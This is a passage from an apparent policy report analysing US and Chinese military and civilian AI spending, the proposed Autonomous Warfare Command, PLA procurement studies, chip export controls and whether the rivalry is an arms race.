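All of the $102.5 billion depended on a $350 billion reconciliation bill, of which AI and autonomy made up 29%. *'Not an option'* (Insinna, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Republicans Mitch McConnell and Susan Collins, two of the most senior Senate appropriators, already doubted that the bill would pass. In the same month, House appropriators criticised the administration's plan as "risky and uncoordinated" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

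In July, House Republican leaders proposed a reconciliation framework with $60 billion for defence, about $290 billion less than the request, and the House adopted the budget resolution by two votes. Mesa (2026) reports in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* that the Senate did not vote on a budget resolution before the November elections. Republicans lost those elections, and on 12 November President Trump urged Republican senators to pass the full $350 billion before Democrats take control of Congress in January.

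A week later Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen". Newsroom America reports that he left room for a smaller bill to fill the gap in the defence budget left by Venezuela and Iran. That gap is largely in munitions, because the war with Iran used up missiles and other weapons faster than factories could replace them. If a smaller bill passes, it will probably pay for replacing those weapons before it pays for new AI computing centres.

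Republicans had not formally given up on the bill in the second half of November. Santaliz (2026), in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*, reports that John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, still called reconciliation an "option", though he also wanted to explore a deal with Democrats. But House Republicans told her that the bill could not pass without matching spending cuts, and the House had only 16 days in session left. House Republican leaders had just abandoned a procedural vote because 14 of their members did not turn up.

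That leaves the regular appropriations bills, which contain far less money for drones. The House Appropriations Committee included $1 billion for DAWG and $1.4 billion for a joint task force that defends against drones. The Senate Appropriations Committee added $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for the task force, within a total of $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. The House amount looks like the part of the DAWG request that the administration always meant to fund through the regular budget. The Senate's $3 billion seems to come on top of that part, for a total of about $4 billion. DAWG would then receive between 2% and 7% of what the administration requested.

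The AI infrastructure has probably fared no better. The Senate committee's own figures account for most of the nearly $69 billion in mandatory requests that it moved into its regular bill:

| Moved into the Senate committee's regular bill | Amount |
|---|---|
| New multi-year munitions contracts | $40.6 billion |
| Golden Dome missile defence | $9.4 billion |
| F-35 fighter aircraft | $5.7 billion |
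| DAWG | $3.0 billion |
| Defence against drones | $2.0 billion |
| Everything else (the remainder) | about $8 billion |

The committee could have moved at most about a sixth of the $46 billion for AI infrastructure into the remaining $8 billion.

The committee also did not increase the overall budget to make room for additions. Its bill totals $1,072.7 billion, $25 million less than the administration requested for the same activities, so any money it added in one place had to come from another. This makes it harder to increase AI funding in later negotiations, because the money has to come out of a programme that already has supporters.

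The Senate Appropriations Committee also points out that stopgap laws do not extend programmes that depend on reconciliation money, and that agencies have been slow to commit it. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the government had committed only half of the law's funds. At that rate, the Pentagon might have committed only about $50 billion in the first year even if Congress had approved the full $102.5 billion.

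The Pentagon will get an estimated $10 billion to $25 billion for AI and autonomy in 2027. This rough estimate is based on the amounts in the two committees' bills, plus the $9.6 billion that is probably in the regular budget. It assumes that Congress keeps the $9.6 billion, and it leaves out drones that the armed services buy through their own accounts. Including those drones would raise the estimate, as would a late deal on reconciliation. The estimate is much closer to the 2026 request of $13.4 billion than to the $113 billion in the 2027 headlines.

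The Senate committee published its bill seven weeks into the fiscal year it is meant to fund, and the House and Senate versions still differ. Foreign governments that respond to the April request may be reacting to a sum several times larger than the Pentagon receives.

The House bill would also let Hegseth cut $1 billion across the Pentagon on the assumption that AI tools will save that much, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, who oppose the bill and call the assumption false. If Hegseth makes the cuts before the savings appear, offices will have fewer people and a strong reason to rely on AI whether or not it works well. A billion dollars is small for the Pentagon, but budgeting for AI savings in advance could speed up deployment without any spending on AI.

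### A new command for autonomous warfare

The administration has gone ahead with a new organisation although funding has stalled. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would put the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters led by a four-star officer, the highest rank in normal use. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers the Army and Navy have to buy their own equipment and manage their own people.

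The latest plan is an internal memo of 30 November, described by Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. It set these deadlines:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services to create career fields in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on the command's powers |
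| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a nominee for commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability, when the command can begin its basic work |

The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems while "winning the cost exchange". Winning the exchange means destroying an enemy's expensive equipment with cheap drones, or stopping cheap drones without using an expensive missile on each.

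Congress must authorise a new combatant command of this kind. The Senate Armed Services Committee has included permission for a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command in its annual defence policy bill. According to Novelly, the provision allows the Pentagon to create the command but does not require it to. If Congress does not act, according to the memo, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Delegation could give the project a headquarters and a leader without the full legal powers that Hegseth wants.

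Funding is the command's weaker point. According to Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, the start-up money was to come from the same doubtful reconciliation bill. Without that money, the Pentagon could begin with its existing staff and equipment, but it could hardly buy drones on the planned scale. Over a longer period, the command may matter more than one year's budget, because a permanent headquarters would argue for autonomous systems in every later budget, including under administrations that care less about them. It could also make testing more consistent than it is across separate drone offices, if its commander makes that a priority.

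### Civilian agencies

Outside the Pentagon, the sums are small. All civilian AI contracts in the latest Brookings batch have a combined potential value of about $1.1 billion. The Department of Health and Human Services has 134 of these contracts, with a potential value of $138 million, about five times the 2024 figure of $27 million. NASA has 71 contracts worth up to $45 million, slightly less than before.

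Denford and colleagues rank these two agencies second and third by number of contracts, but together they hold less than a fifth of the total value of civilian contracts. The remaining $900 million or so is in about 220 contracts at other civilian agencies, so some agencies with few contracts must have much larger ones. The search found AI contracts at only 28 of the 441 federal agencies, up from 17 in 2022.

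If grants account for most of the AI Index's $20.4 billion, the government probably spends more on civilian AI research than on civilian AI purchases. Grants mainly pay for developing AI rather than using it. They can also pay for work on making AI safer, but the total does not show how much.

Contracts are a poor guide to how much AI civilian agencies use. Federal agencies also publish inventories of their AI uses, and the combined list for 2024 had more than 1,700 entries from 37 agencies, excluding the Pentagon. More agencies reported using AI than hold contracts that mention it. However, the number of entries doesn't measure the scale of use, since a small trial and a system that handles thousands of benefit claims each count as one entry.

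Recorded spending is also a poor measure of use because some AI companies charge agencies almost nothing. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the rest of the government, announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each offer their chatbots to federal agencies for $1. Google followed at 47 cents per agency. Anthropic's federal business has since largely ended after a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. At such prices, a department can give AI to its whole staff while adding almost nothing to recorded spending. The companies presumably hope that agencies will depend on the tools by the time the introductory prices end. Recorded spending could then jump without any increase in use.

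## What are China and other governments spending?

No reliable world total for military AI spending exists. China's armed forces have published thousands of purchasing documents that mention AI, but the awards with a stated price add up to only about half a billion dollars over two years. For many other governments, the most reliable figures cover the whole military budget, of which AI is an unknown share.

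SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military budgets, estimates that world military spending in 2025 was $2,887 billion, or 2.5% of the world's economic output. Spending rose by 2.9% after inflation, and by 9.2% outside the United States. Even if $100 billion of the total had gone to AI, a deliberately high guess, that would be only 3.5% of military spending.

### Why nobody can add it up

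Many governments keep the details of their military spending secret. SIPRI estimates that Russia classified about 79% of its national defence budget in 2025, up from 73% a year earlier. China publishes a yearly defence budget total, but FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, points out that the total leaves out undeclared research and classified programmes.

More open governments also struggle to measure their AI spending, because officials don't agree on what counts as AI. When Patrick Shanahan, then the US deputy defence secretary, was asked in October 2018 how much the Pentagon was spending on AI, he said the place to start was its spending on cloud computing, according to C4ISRNET's *The Pentagon doesn’t know how much it is spending on AI* (2018). SCSP (2024), an American policy group, found that the US government still had no standardised reporting of its funding for AI research.

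The term "dual-use", for technology with both civilian and military uses, doesn't help much in comparing governments' AI spending. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, calls it "somewhat ill-defined". Her own definition ranges from commercial cloud services that armies rent to software that guides a drone to its target. A government that counts cloud services will report far more AI spending than one that counts only targeting software, even if both buy the same things.

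Armies also buy AI as part of weapons. Suppose an army buys a million drones for $1,000 each, and $50 of that pays for a chip and software that recognise targets. Its AI spending is either $50 million or $1 billion, depending on whether an analyst counts only the chip and software or the whole drone. If the army runs a free, downloadable model on computers it already owns, its accounts show no AI purchase.

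Commercial market estimates don't resolve the uncertainty about government spending. RankmyAI's *The Military AI Landscape in 2026* cites firms that valued the global military AI market at $10 billion to $11 billion in 2024 and 2025. Their forecasts range from about $19 billion by 2030 to more than $60 billion by 2034, which implies growth of roughly 12% to 20% a year. The Pentagon's 2026 request for AI and autonomy was $13.4 billion, more than these firms' estimates for the whole world, so they must be using a much narrower definition or missing a lot of spending.

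### China's overall military budget

Even China's total military spending is uncertain. AFP's *China raises defence budget by 7% for 2026* (2026) puts the official budget at 1.91 trillion yuan, or $276.8 billion. For 2025, CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* compares an official figure of about $246.5 billion with outside estimates of $335.5 billion from SIPRI and $341 billion from the International Institute for Strategic Studies. The Pentagon thinks real spending may be 32% to 63% above the official budget, which for 2025 would mean $325 billion to $402 billion.

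That range is $76 billion wide, nearly fifty times the best-known estimate of China's military AI spending, so outsiders could fail to notice spending on a large AI programme.

China's official budget rose by 12% in dollars between 2025 and 2026 but by only 7% in yuan, because the yuan strengthened. A dollar also buys more in China than in the United States, and FDD notes that falling Chinese prices stretch the budget further.

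The newest estimate covers all types of military equipment. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*, published on 4 December 2026, reports an estimate by the Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy, that China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. That would be around half of SIPRI's estimate of China's total military spending. Even if the figure is correct, the lead could come from ships and missiles, so it is weak evidence about AI spending.

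### Three studies of Chinese purchases

The best evidence on Chinese military AI comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It has published three studies of purchasing documents from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

In 2021 CSET examined more than 66,000 purchasing records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020, and found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment. About 1.9% of the PLA's public contracts between April and November 2020 involved AI or autonomy. (That percentage must refer to a narrower group than the 66,000 records, since 343 is only 0.5% of them.) CSET judged that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, which it called a minimum, and that the US military was spending roughly the same amount.

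CSET may have applied the 1.9% AI share it found in public contracts to all of the PLA's equipment spending. Its $1.6 billion estimate is 1.9% of about $84 billion, a plausible figure for all Chinese military equipment at the time. If so, the estimate depends on secret purchases having about the same share of AI as public ones. The contracts also date from before ChatGPT, so the study is now mainly useful as history.

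In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) used keyword searches and a language model to find 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The notices name 1,560 winning organisations. Only 2,090 of the notices state a price, and these total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each.

Purchases grew between the two years, but not dramatically. The study has no contracts from January to April 2023, so it compares May to December in each year. The number of notices rose from 1,039 to 1,249, or 20% (the study gives 16%), and their value rose by 12.5%. The comparison leaves out the first four months of the year, which account for about a third of the money, so the true growth rate could be quite different.

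If the notices without a price were worth as much on average as those with one, the total would be about $730 million, or $370 million a year. That is less than a quarter of the minimum that CSET estimated for 2020. The large purchases are probably secret or part of bigger contracts, though CSET's estimate may also have been too high. China is unlikely to have cut its military AI spending by three quarters during a drive to adopt the technology.

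The $1.6 billion figure still seems to be the latest estimate of total spending with a published method. If that floor had grown by 12.5% a year, as the value of the recent notices did, it would have reached about $2.9 billion by 2025. This is a crude extrapolation from a small sample, and actual spending could be several times higher.

State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties still lead the market, making up eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most awards. But among the 338 suppliers with at least two contracts, nearly three quarters are companies that report no state ownership, and two thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. McFaul and colleagues connect this to *military-civil fusion*, China's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defence work, although they cannot show that the policy caused it. Many of the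 companies that report no state ownership probably have informal ties to the state that their websites don't mention.

### What the PLA is asking for

In *China’s Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied an earlier step in the purchasing process. They gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, in which the PLA describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. Their report covers the requests about command, communications, intelligence, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting, and mostly leaves robots and autonomous vehicles for later work.

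Many requests concern *decision-support systems*, software that gathers information and suggests options to a commander. One requested system would predict international events from news and other open sources. Another would let an operator control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

Most requests about targeting involve finding, identifying and tracking a target, and fewer involve assessing the damage after a strike. The PLA is particularly interested in ships and submarines. It wants software that recognises vessels from underwater sound, and data on ocean temperature, salinity and background noise that would make submarines easier to detect. Probasco and colleagues interpret this as an effort to counter American advantages at sea, though they acknowledge that some of the data would also be useful for weather forecasting or research.

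Other PLA requests have little to do with conventional battle. One is for a library of fake video, images, audio and text in at least ten languages, and another is for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. The PLA has also asked for systems to guard its own bases, including one order for more than 1,000 cameras and 250 drones, and for tools to check soldiers' phones for signs of gambling.

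The three researchers also wrote about the documents in *Foreign Affairs*. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, their article describes projects for drone swarms that would identify and track targets and coordinate attacks on them independently. Such swarms could be autonomous weapons. The PLA may not have working versions, because a request shows only that it wants to develop something.

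Probasco and colleagues did not try to measure how many of the requests led to a usable system. There are about three requests for every published award over the same two years, but the PLA may not publish every award, so this ratio doesn't show how many requests failed. The researchers also chose not to count requests by type, since many are vague or cover several tasks. The requests therefore show the range of what the PLA wants but not how it divides its money.

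The sample is also skewed towards small projects. The PLA published these requests partly to reach companies that had never worked for it, and most of the requests have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. The researchers found no request for a major weapon and had no classified documents. Public requests will therefore tend to make Chinese military AI look like cheap experiments, even if large secret programmes exist. The findings are also hard to check, because the documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

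### "Intelligentized" warfare

Chinese doctrine helps explain the emphasis on data and command. The PLA describes its modernisation in three overlapping stages: *mechanization*, which adds modern vehicles and weapons; *informatization*, which connects them through networks; and *intelligentization*, which uses AI to analyse the information and speed up decisions. Probasco and colleagues link the last stage to two ideas about how to win a war: paralysing an enemy by striking the sensors, communications and command posts that let its forces work together, and using AI to find the weak points in that system.

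An army that follows this doctrine will spread its AI spending across sensors, networks and software, which makes it harder to see than spending on a fleet of new aircraft.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 Chinese military journals and newspapers. It found that the PLA wants AI to strengthen its *kill chain*, the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Many PLA decision-makers have begun to see that integrating AI will be difficult and could create weaknesses for an enemy to exploit.

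In July 2026 China's leader, Xi Jinping, told senior officials that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). He also called for rigorous testing for combat, which may not cover safety.

Official Chinese doctrine still gives human commanders the final decision. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles that the PLA's official newspaper published between January 2018 and June 2026. Articles asserting the human commander's final authority rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. AI coverage also grew, from 967 articles to 2,513, so the share asserting that authority rose only from roughly 5% to 6%. Lim notes that these counts show what the PLA is willing to endorse in public, not what its officers believe.

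Lim doubts the promise will last. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Lim argues that Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes machines can compensate for them. Probasco and colleagues also find that the PLA sees decision-support software as a remedy for weaknesses in its officer corps. If Lim and Probasco and colleagues are right, China has a reason to keep buying such systems whatever its rivals do.

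### Ukraine, Russia and other states

Ukraine spent an estimated $84.1 billion on its military in 2025, up 20% in a year and equal to 40% of its economy. Russia spent an estimated $190 billion, or 7.5% of its economy. SIPRI reports that Russia has moved towards buying large numbers of cheap weapons and has rapidly expanded its use of drones, partly to make up for lost aircraft and armoured vehicles. The spending totals include soldiers' pay, shells and fuel, and SIPRI does not list spending on drones or AI separately.

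Drone spending would also be a poor proxy for AI spending. Bego notes that AI in Ukraine mainly helps human pilots lock on to targets and cope with jamming, so many drones contain little or no AI. She thinks Russia spends little on AI by world standards but has large ambitions for it.

The European Union's members spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly double what they spent a decade earlier. Bego says that a growing share goes to new technology, including AI, but gives no figure. Private investors expect defence orders to continue. Venture capital funds put $7.7 billion into American and European defence start-ups between January and October 2025, more than twice as much as in all of 2024. Investment in defence technology in the United States is still about three times that in the European NATO countries combined.

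South Korea's government steers large industrial groups and technology companies into military production, and the country has become an important arms exporter. In Israel, many technology workers have served in the armed forces, and companies turn that experience into products. By one ranking, Israel's AI industry is the seventh largest in the world, although its economy is the 29th largest.

Changes in a country's total military budget are a poor guide to its AI spending. Japan's budget grew by 9.7% in 2025, but its purchases centred on long-range missiles and surveillance systems. India's grew by 8.9%, and its conflict with Pakistan that May raised spending on military aircraft. US military spending fell by 7.5% in 2025, mainly because Congress provided no new money for military aid to Ukraine through the Pentagon, but the value of federal AI contracts was growing quickly around that time.

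### Civilian programmes

Civilian AI spending is far larger than spending on any known military programme. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres in 2026, about a third of what the world spends on its armed forces. America's biggest technology companies account for about $670 billion of that.

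The state-owned Bank of China has committed $140 billion to China's AI build-out, according to IFP's *Special Compute Zones*. This is nearly ninety times the estimated minimum that the PLA spent on AI in 2020, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The bank's commitment presumably consists largely of loans and investments that it expects to recover, and it may take years to pay out.

Governments are also backing their own computing centres. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts the AI supercomputers that states own or share with companies:

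| Region | State-backed AI supercomputers, 2025 |
|---|---|
| China | 85 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 44 |
| North America | 41 |
| East Asia and Pacific, without China | 27 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 8 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 3 |
| South Asia | 2 |

Europe and Central Asia had only three in 2018. The count doesn't adjust for size, so China may not lead in computing power even though it leads in number. Private companies also own most of the world's large AI computers, and governments and their armies can rent time on them instead of building their own centres.

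European governments awarded AI contracts worth about $3.7 billion between 2013 and 2024, with about a third of that, $1.25 billion, awarded in 2024. The contracts are largely civilian. Health and education bodies are among the main buyers, and the published breakdown has no separate category for defence.

The American total for the same years is $3.9 billion, but it isn't directly comparable to Europe's $3.7 billion, because it counts money committed, while many European figures are contract ceilings. If European buyers commit as small a share of their ceilings as US agencies recently have, they have actually spent a small fraction of the $3.7 billion. The European figure also excludes grants, which made up more than three quarters of American public support for AI.

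### Which comparisons are fair?

The whole-budget figures in the table come from SIPRI, except the European Union's, which comes from Bego. "Reported" means SIPRI does not mark the figure as its own estimate.

| What the figure covers | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| China: military AI, 2020 | Over $1.6 billion | Estimate (a floor) |
| China: AI award notices with a price, 2023–24 | $535.5 million | Contracts |
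| China: Bank of China's AI commitment | $140 billion | Plan |
| China: official defence budget, 2026 | $276.8 billion | Plan |
| China: all military equipment, 2024 | $158 billion | Estimate |
| China: whole military, 2025 | $336 billion | Estimate |
| Russia: whole military, 2025 | $190 billion | Estimate |
| Ukraine: whole military, 2025 | $84.1 billion | Estimate |
| India: whole military, 2025 | $92.1 billion | Reported |
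| UK: whole military, 2025 | $89.0 billion | Reported |
| Japan: whole military, 2025 | $62.2 billion | Reported |
| Israel: whole military, 2025 | $48.3 billion | Reported |
| South Korea: whole military, 2025 | $47.8 billion | Reported |
| European NATO members: whole military, 2025 | $559 billion | Estimate |
| European Union: whole defence, 2025 | €381 billion | Estimate |
| UK: public AI contracts, 2013–24 | $1.6 billion | Contracts (often ceilings) |
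| Germany: public AI contracts, 2013–24 | $505 million | Contracts (often ceilings) |
| France: public AI contracts, 2013–24 | $320 million | Contracts (often ceilings) |
| United States: Pentagon AI and autonomy, 2026 | $13.4 billion | Request |

SIPRI's figures allow a fair comparison of whole military budgets. The United States spent 2.8 times as much as China in 2025, down from 3.2 times in 2024, although lower Chinese prices make the real gap smaller. The contract figures for Britain, Germany and France are also comparable because they share a method. Germany is catching up with Britain, which awarded about three times as much as Germany over the full period but only 2.2 times as much in 2024.

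The table doesn't show whether the United States or China spends more on military AI. The United States probably does, because its military budget is nearly three times as large and its AI requests have grown quickly, but the size of its lead is unknown. The $7.2 billion of American AI contracts is about thirteen times the $535.5 million of Chinese notices, but the Chinese figure covers a shorter period and mostly small, public purchases. The Pentagon's request and the PLA's floor aren't comparable either, because the first is the amount the Pentagon asked for and the second is a minimum estimate of what the PLA spends.

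## Is this an arms race?

The United States and China are both spending more on military AI, but two countries can arm at the same time for separate reasons. The build-up is an arms race only if military spending is rising unusually fast, each side is responding to the other, and each side wants to be stronger than its rival rather than just to own a useful technology.

The hardest thing to show is that the two sides are responding to each other. A model by the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson helps explain why.

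### Richardson's two equations

Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, writes the model for countries A and B as:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is A's level of arms, y is B's, and dx/dt is how fast A's arms are growing. The term ky is A's reaction to its rival. The more arms B has, the faster A builds, and k is the strength of that reaction. The term −ax is the cost burden, which slows A down as its own arsenal grows. The constant g is A's standing grievance, a pressure to arm that would remain even if neither country had weapons. It is negative if A is content. The second equation describes B in the same way.

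The build-up settles if the product of the two cost burdens exceeds the product of the two reactions (ab > kl), and it spirals if it is smaller. The figures below are invented and assume two identical countries that each start with arms worth $20 billion.

| | Settles | Spirals |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the rival (k and l) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Cost burden (a and b) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Grievance (g and h) | $10 billion a year | $10 billion a year |
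| Each side's arms after 1 year | $26 billion | $32 billion |
| After 5 years | $40 billion | $93 billion |
| After 10 years | $47 billion | $211 billion |
| In the end | $50 billion | No limit |

In the first year of the settling case, each side adds 0.2 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 + 10 = $6 billion. In the spiralling case, each side adds 0.5 × 20 − 0.4 × 20 + 10 = $12 billion, and that amount grows every year.

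Spending can spiral even when neither country is hostile. If the grievance in the second column were −$1 billion, meaning both sides were mildly content, each would still add $1 billion in the first year and more in every later one. Richardson concluded that "much of what is blamed as aggressive intentions" is defensiveness, according to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*.

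Suppose a country ignores its rival (k = 0) but has a cost burden of 0.2 and the same $10 billion of pressure from, say, its own arms industry. Its arms go from $20 billion to $26 billion to $40 billion, exactly as in the first column. As Smith points out, we therefore cannot tell from growth figures alone whether a country is reacting to a rival or following a purely domestic process. Richardson's equations fitted the budgets of the four main continental powers before 1914 very well, but Smith finds limited evidence for stable equations of this kind in later military spending. India and Pakistan seemed to follow one until about 1997, when the pattern broke down.

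The difference shows when one side changes course. If B disarmed and stayed disarmed, A's spending would eventually settle at $25 billion if A reacted to B, but would still settle at $50 billion if A ignored B. We should therefore look at what each government did after the other did something new.

### Is spending rising unusually fast?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre uses Michael Wallace's thresholds for identifying an arms race. Military spending normally grows by 4% to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10%, and sometimes by 20% to 25%. Total military budgets in the United States and China are not growing that fast. American spending fell in 2025, and China's official budget for 2026 rose by 7%. American spending growth would probably have exceeded 10% if Congress had granted the full 2027 request.

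Spending on AI alone has grown much faster, at least in the United States. Scharre cites an estimate of $5 billion for AI research in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, or 0.7% of the total. The 2026 request of $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, a broader category, is between 1% and 2% of the total. But Wallace meant his thresholds for whole military budgets. Spending on a new technology that starts near zero will easily grow by more than 10% a year, even without an arms race. China's public purchasing notices are too small a sample to settle the question there.

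### Do the two governments respond to each other?

American officials often cite China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the fear of losing the race back to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2019 the US defence secretary pointed to China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, warned about China's progress and called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending. This order of events is consistent with the US reacting to China.

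The Pentagon's strategy fits the idea of an arms race less neatly. In the memo the Department of War (2026) issued in January, Hegseth writes of an "AI arms race" and "Military AI Dominance", so the aim is clearly relative advantage. But the memo never names China, and Hegseth describes the race as driven by the pace of America's private sector. He wants the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, which ties the Pentagon's schedule to American companies' releases rather than to anything the PLA does.

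Probasco and colleagues found Chinese requests for technology to counteract American satellites and find American ships. These are reactions to particular US strengths. The researchers recommend that Washington invest in deception and in ways to defeat Chinese sensors. If the Pentagon takes that advice, it will be responding to a Chinese response, which is how Richardson's cycle works. But many of the requests would make sense for any military that expects to fight at sea.

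### Chip controls as a competitive move

The clearest evidence of action and reaction concerns chips. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (C4ADS, 2026) reports that the most advanced AI chips depend on American technology, and that since 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most powerful ones and has refused those licences for China by default. These controls are meant to slow a rival, not to strengthen the American military directly, so they show the pursuit of relative advantage more clearly than any budget does.

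China's military (the PLA) looked for ways around the controls. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes an analysis of more than 3,800 military tenders from 2019 to 2025. PLA units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times, nearly half the time for two restricted chips from the American company Nvidia. The PLA broadened its sourcing after the controls began. The Chinese government also promoted domestic chips. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, reports recent official guidance to limit Chinese AI developers' use of foreign chips.

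DeepSeek's success in January 2025 gave both governments a reason to continue. DeepSeek had trained its model on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export controls. According to *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026), American officials concluded that the controls had gaps and needed tightening, while Chinese state media concluded that the blockade had failed and that sanctions only pushed Chinese companies to innovate.

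The exchange has sped up in recent months. In July 2026 members of Congress moved three export control measures aimed at China into the annual defence policy bill, and Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In November Washington announced that data centres anywhere in the world would need a US licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China (CNA, 2026, *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'*). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States enforced the rule (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). On 4 December a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of creating a "technological iron curtain" (Faisal, 2026, *Beijing Warns US Chip Curbs Are Building a 'Technological Iron Curtain'*).

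In Richardson's terms, a chip control raises China's cost burden (b) but probably also its grievance (h). In the settling case, raising b from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers China's final level from $50 billion to $37.5 billion. If the control also raises h from $10 billion to $15 billion a year, the final level returns to $50 billion. Nobody has measured either effect, so it isn't clear whether the controls have slowed China's military AI overall.

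American policy has not been consistent either. In December 2025 the Trump administration opened a way for Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, which a government certain it was in a race for military survival would be unlikely to do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats such loosening of export controls as a sign that the US government has not consistently adopted a racing posture.

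### Other reasons to spend more

Two countries can build up their arms at the same time because both are responding to a third, and both armies have studied the war in Ukraine. The war explains the Pentagon's interest in cheap drones and defences against them, which made up just over half of the $102.5 billion it wanted from reconciliation. Ukraine's drones need little computing power, so the war does not explain the $46 billion for computing centres.

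General rearmament may explain some of the growth in military AI purchases. Military spending outside the United States rose by 9.2% in 2025, so AI purchases there would have risen even if AI's share of spending had stayed the same. In the United States, though, AI contracts grew quickly while total military spending fell.

**Industry lobbying.** Transformer reports that Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep pace. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. One official later decided that Altman's claim was a sales pitch. OpenAI's 2025 submission on the government's AI plan mentions China more than 30 times, in support of proposals ranging from data centres to looser copyright rules. Lobbying explains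 much of the rhetoric and probably some of the contracts. It explains the chip controls less well, because Anthropic wanted tighter controls and Nvidia wanted looser ones.

**Domestic politics.** Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." On his first day in office, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. DeepSeek released its model the same day, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited it as proof that the decision was right. Trump had already promised to revoke the order, so the release can't have caused the decision and was used to justify it afterward. Chinese spending also has domestic causes, including Xi's distrust of his own commanders.

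Together, these explanations probably account for most of the growth in spending. They explain little about the chip controls, so the controls are better evidence of rivalry than the budgets are.

### The case against the label, and the reply

Scharre objects that AI is not a weapon. He compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which armies use but mostly serve other purposes. Including private investment would make the spending totals look more like a race but less like an *arms* race, because most of that money does not go to weapons. Scharre still thinks military competition in AI is dangerous, but prefers to call it a security dilemma.

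Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, goes further in a passage that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes, describing the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". According to a passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. Writing in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue that most of Beijing's influential advisers do not expect AGI soon, that China's leaders have not made it a national target, and that the race to AGI is between American companies. Transformer agrees, but its article draws on a paper Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it isn't independent support.

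Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that there is nothing to win, because AI has no endpoint like the Moon landing and knowledge about it spreads so quickly that the leader's progress also advances its rivals. In their view, a country could turn a temporary lead into a lasting victory only by conquering or permanently crippling its competitor. They also warn that talk of a race can create one, since each government sees the other's investment as a threat. AI Impacts adds that the fact that many people are building AI very fast does not show that going fast is in their own interest.

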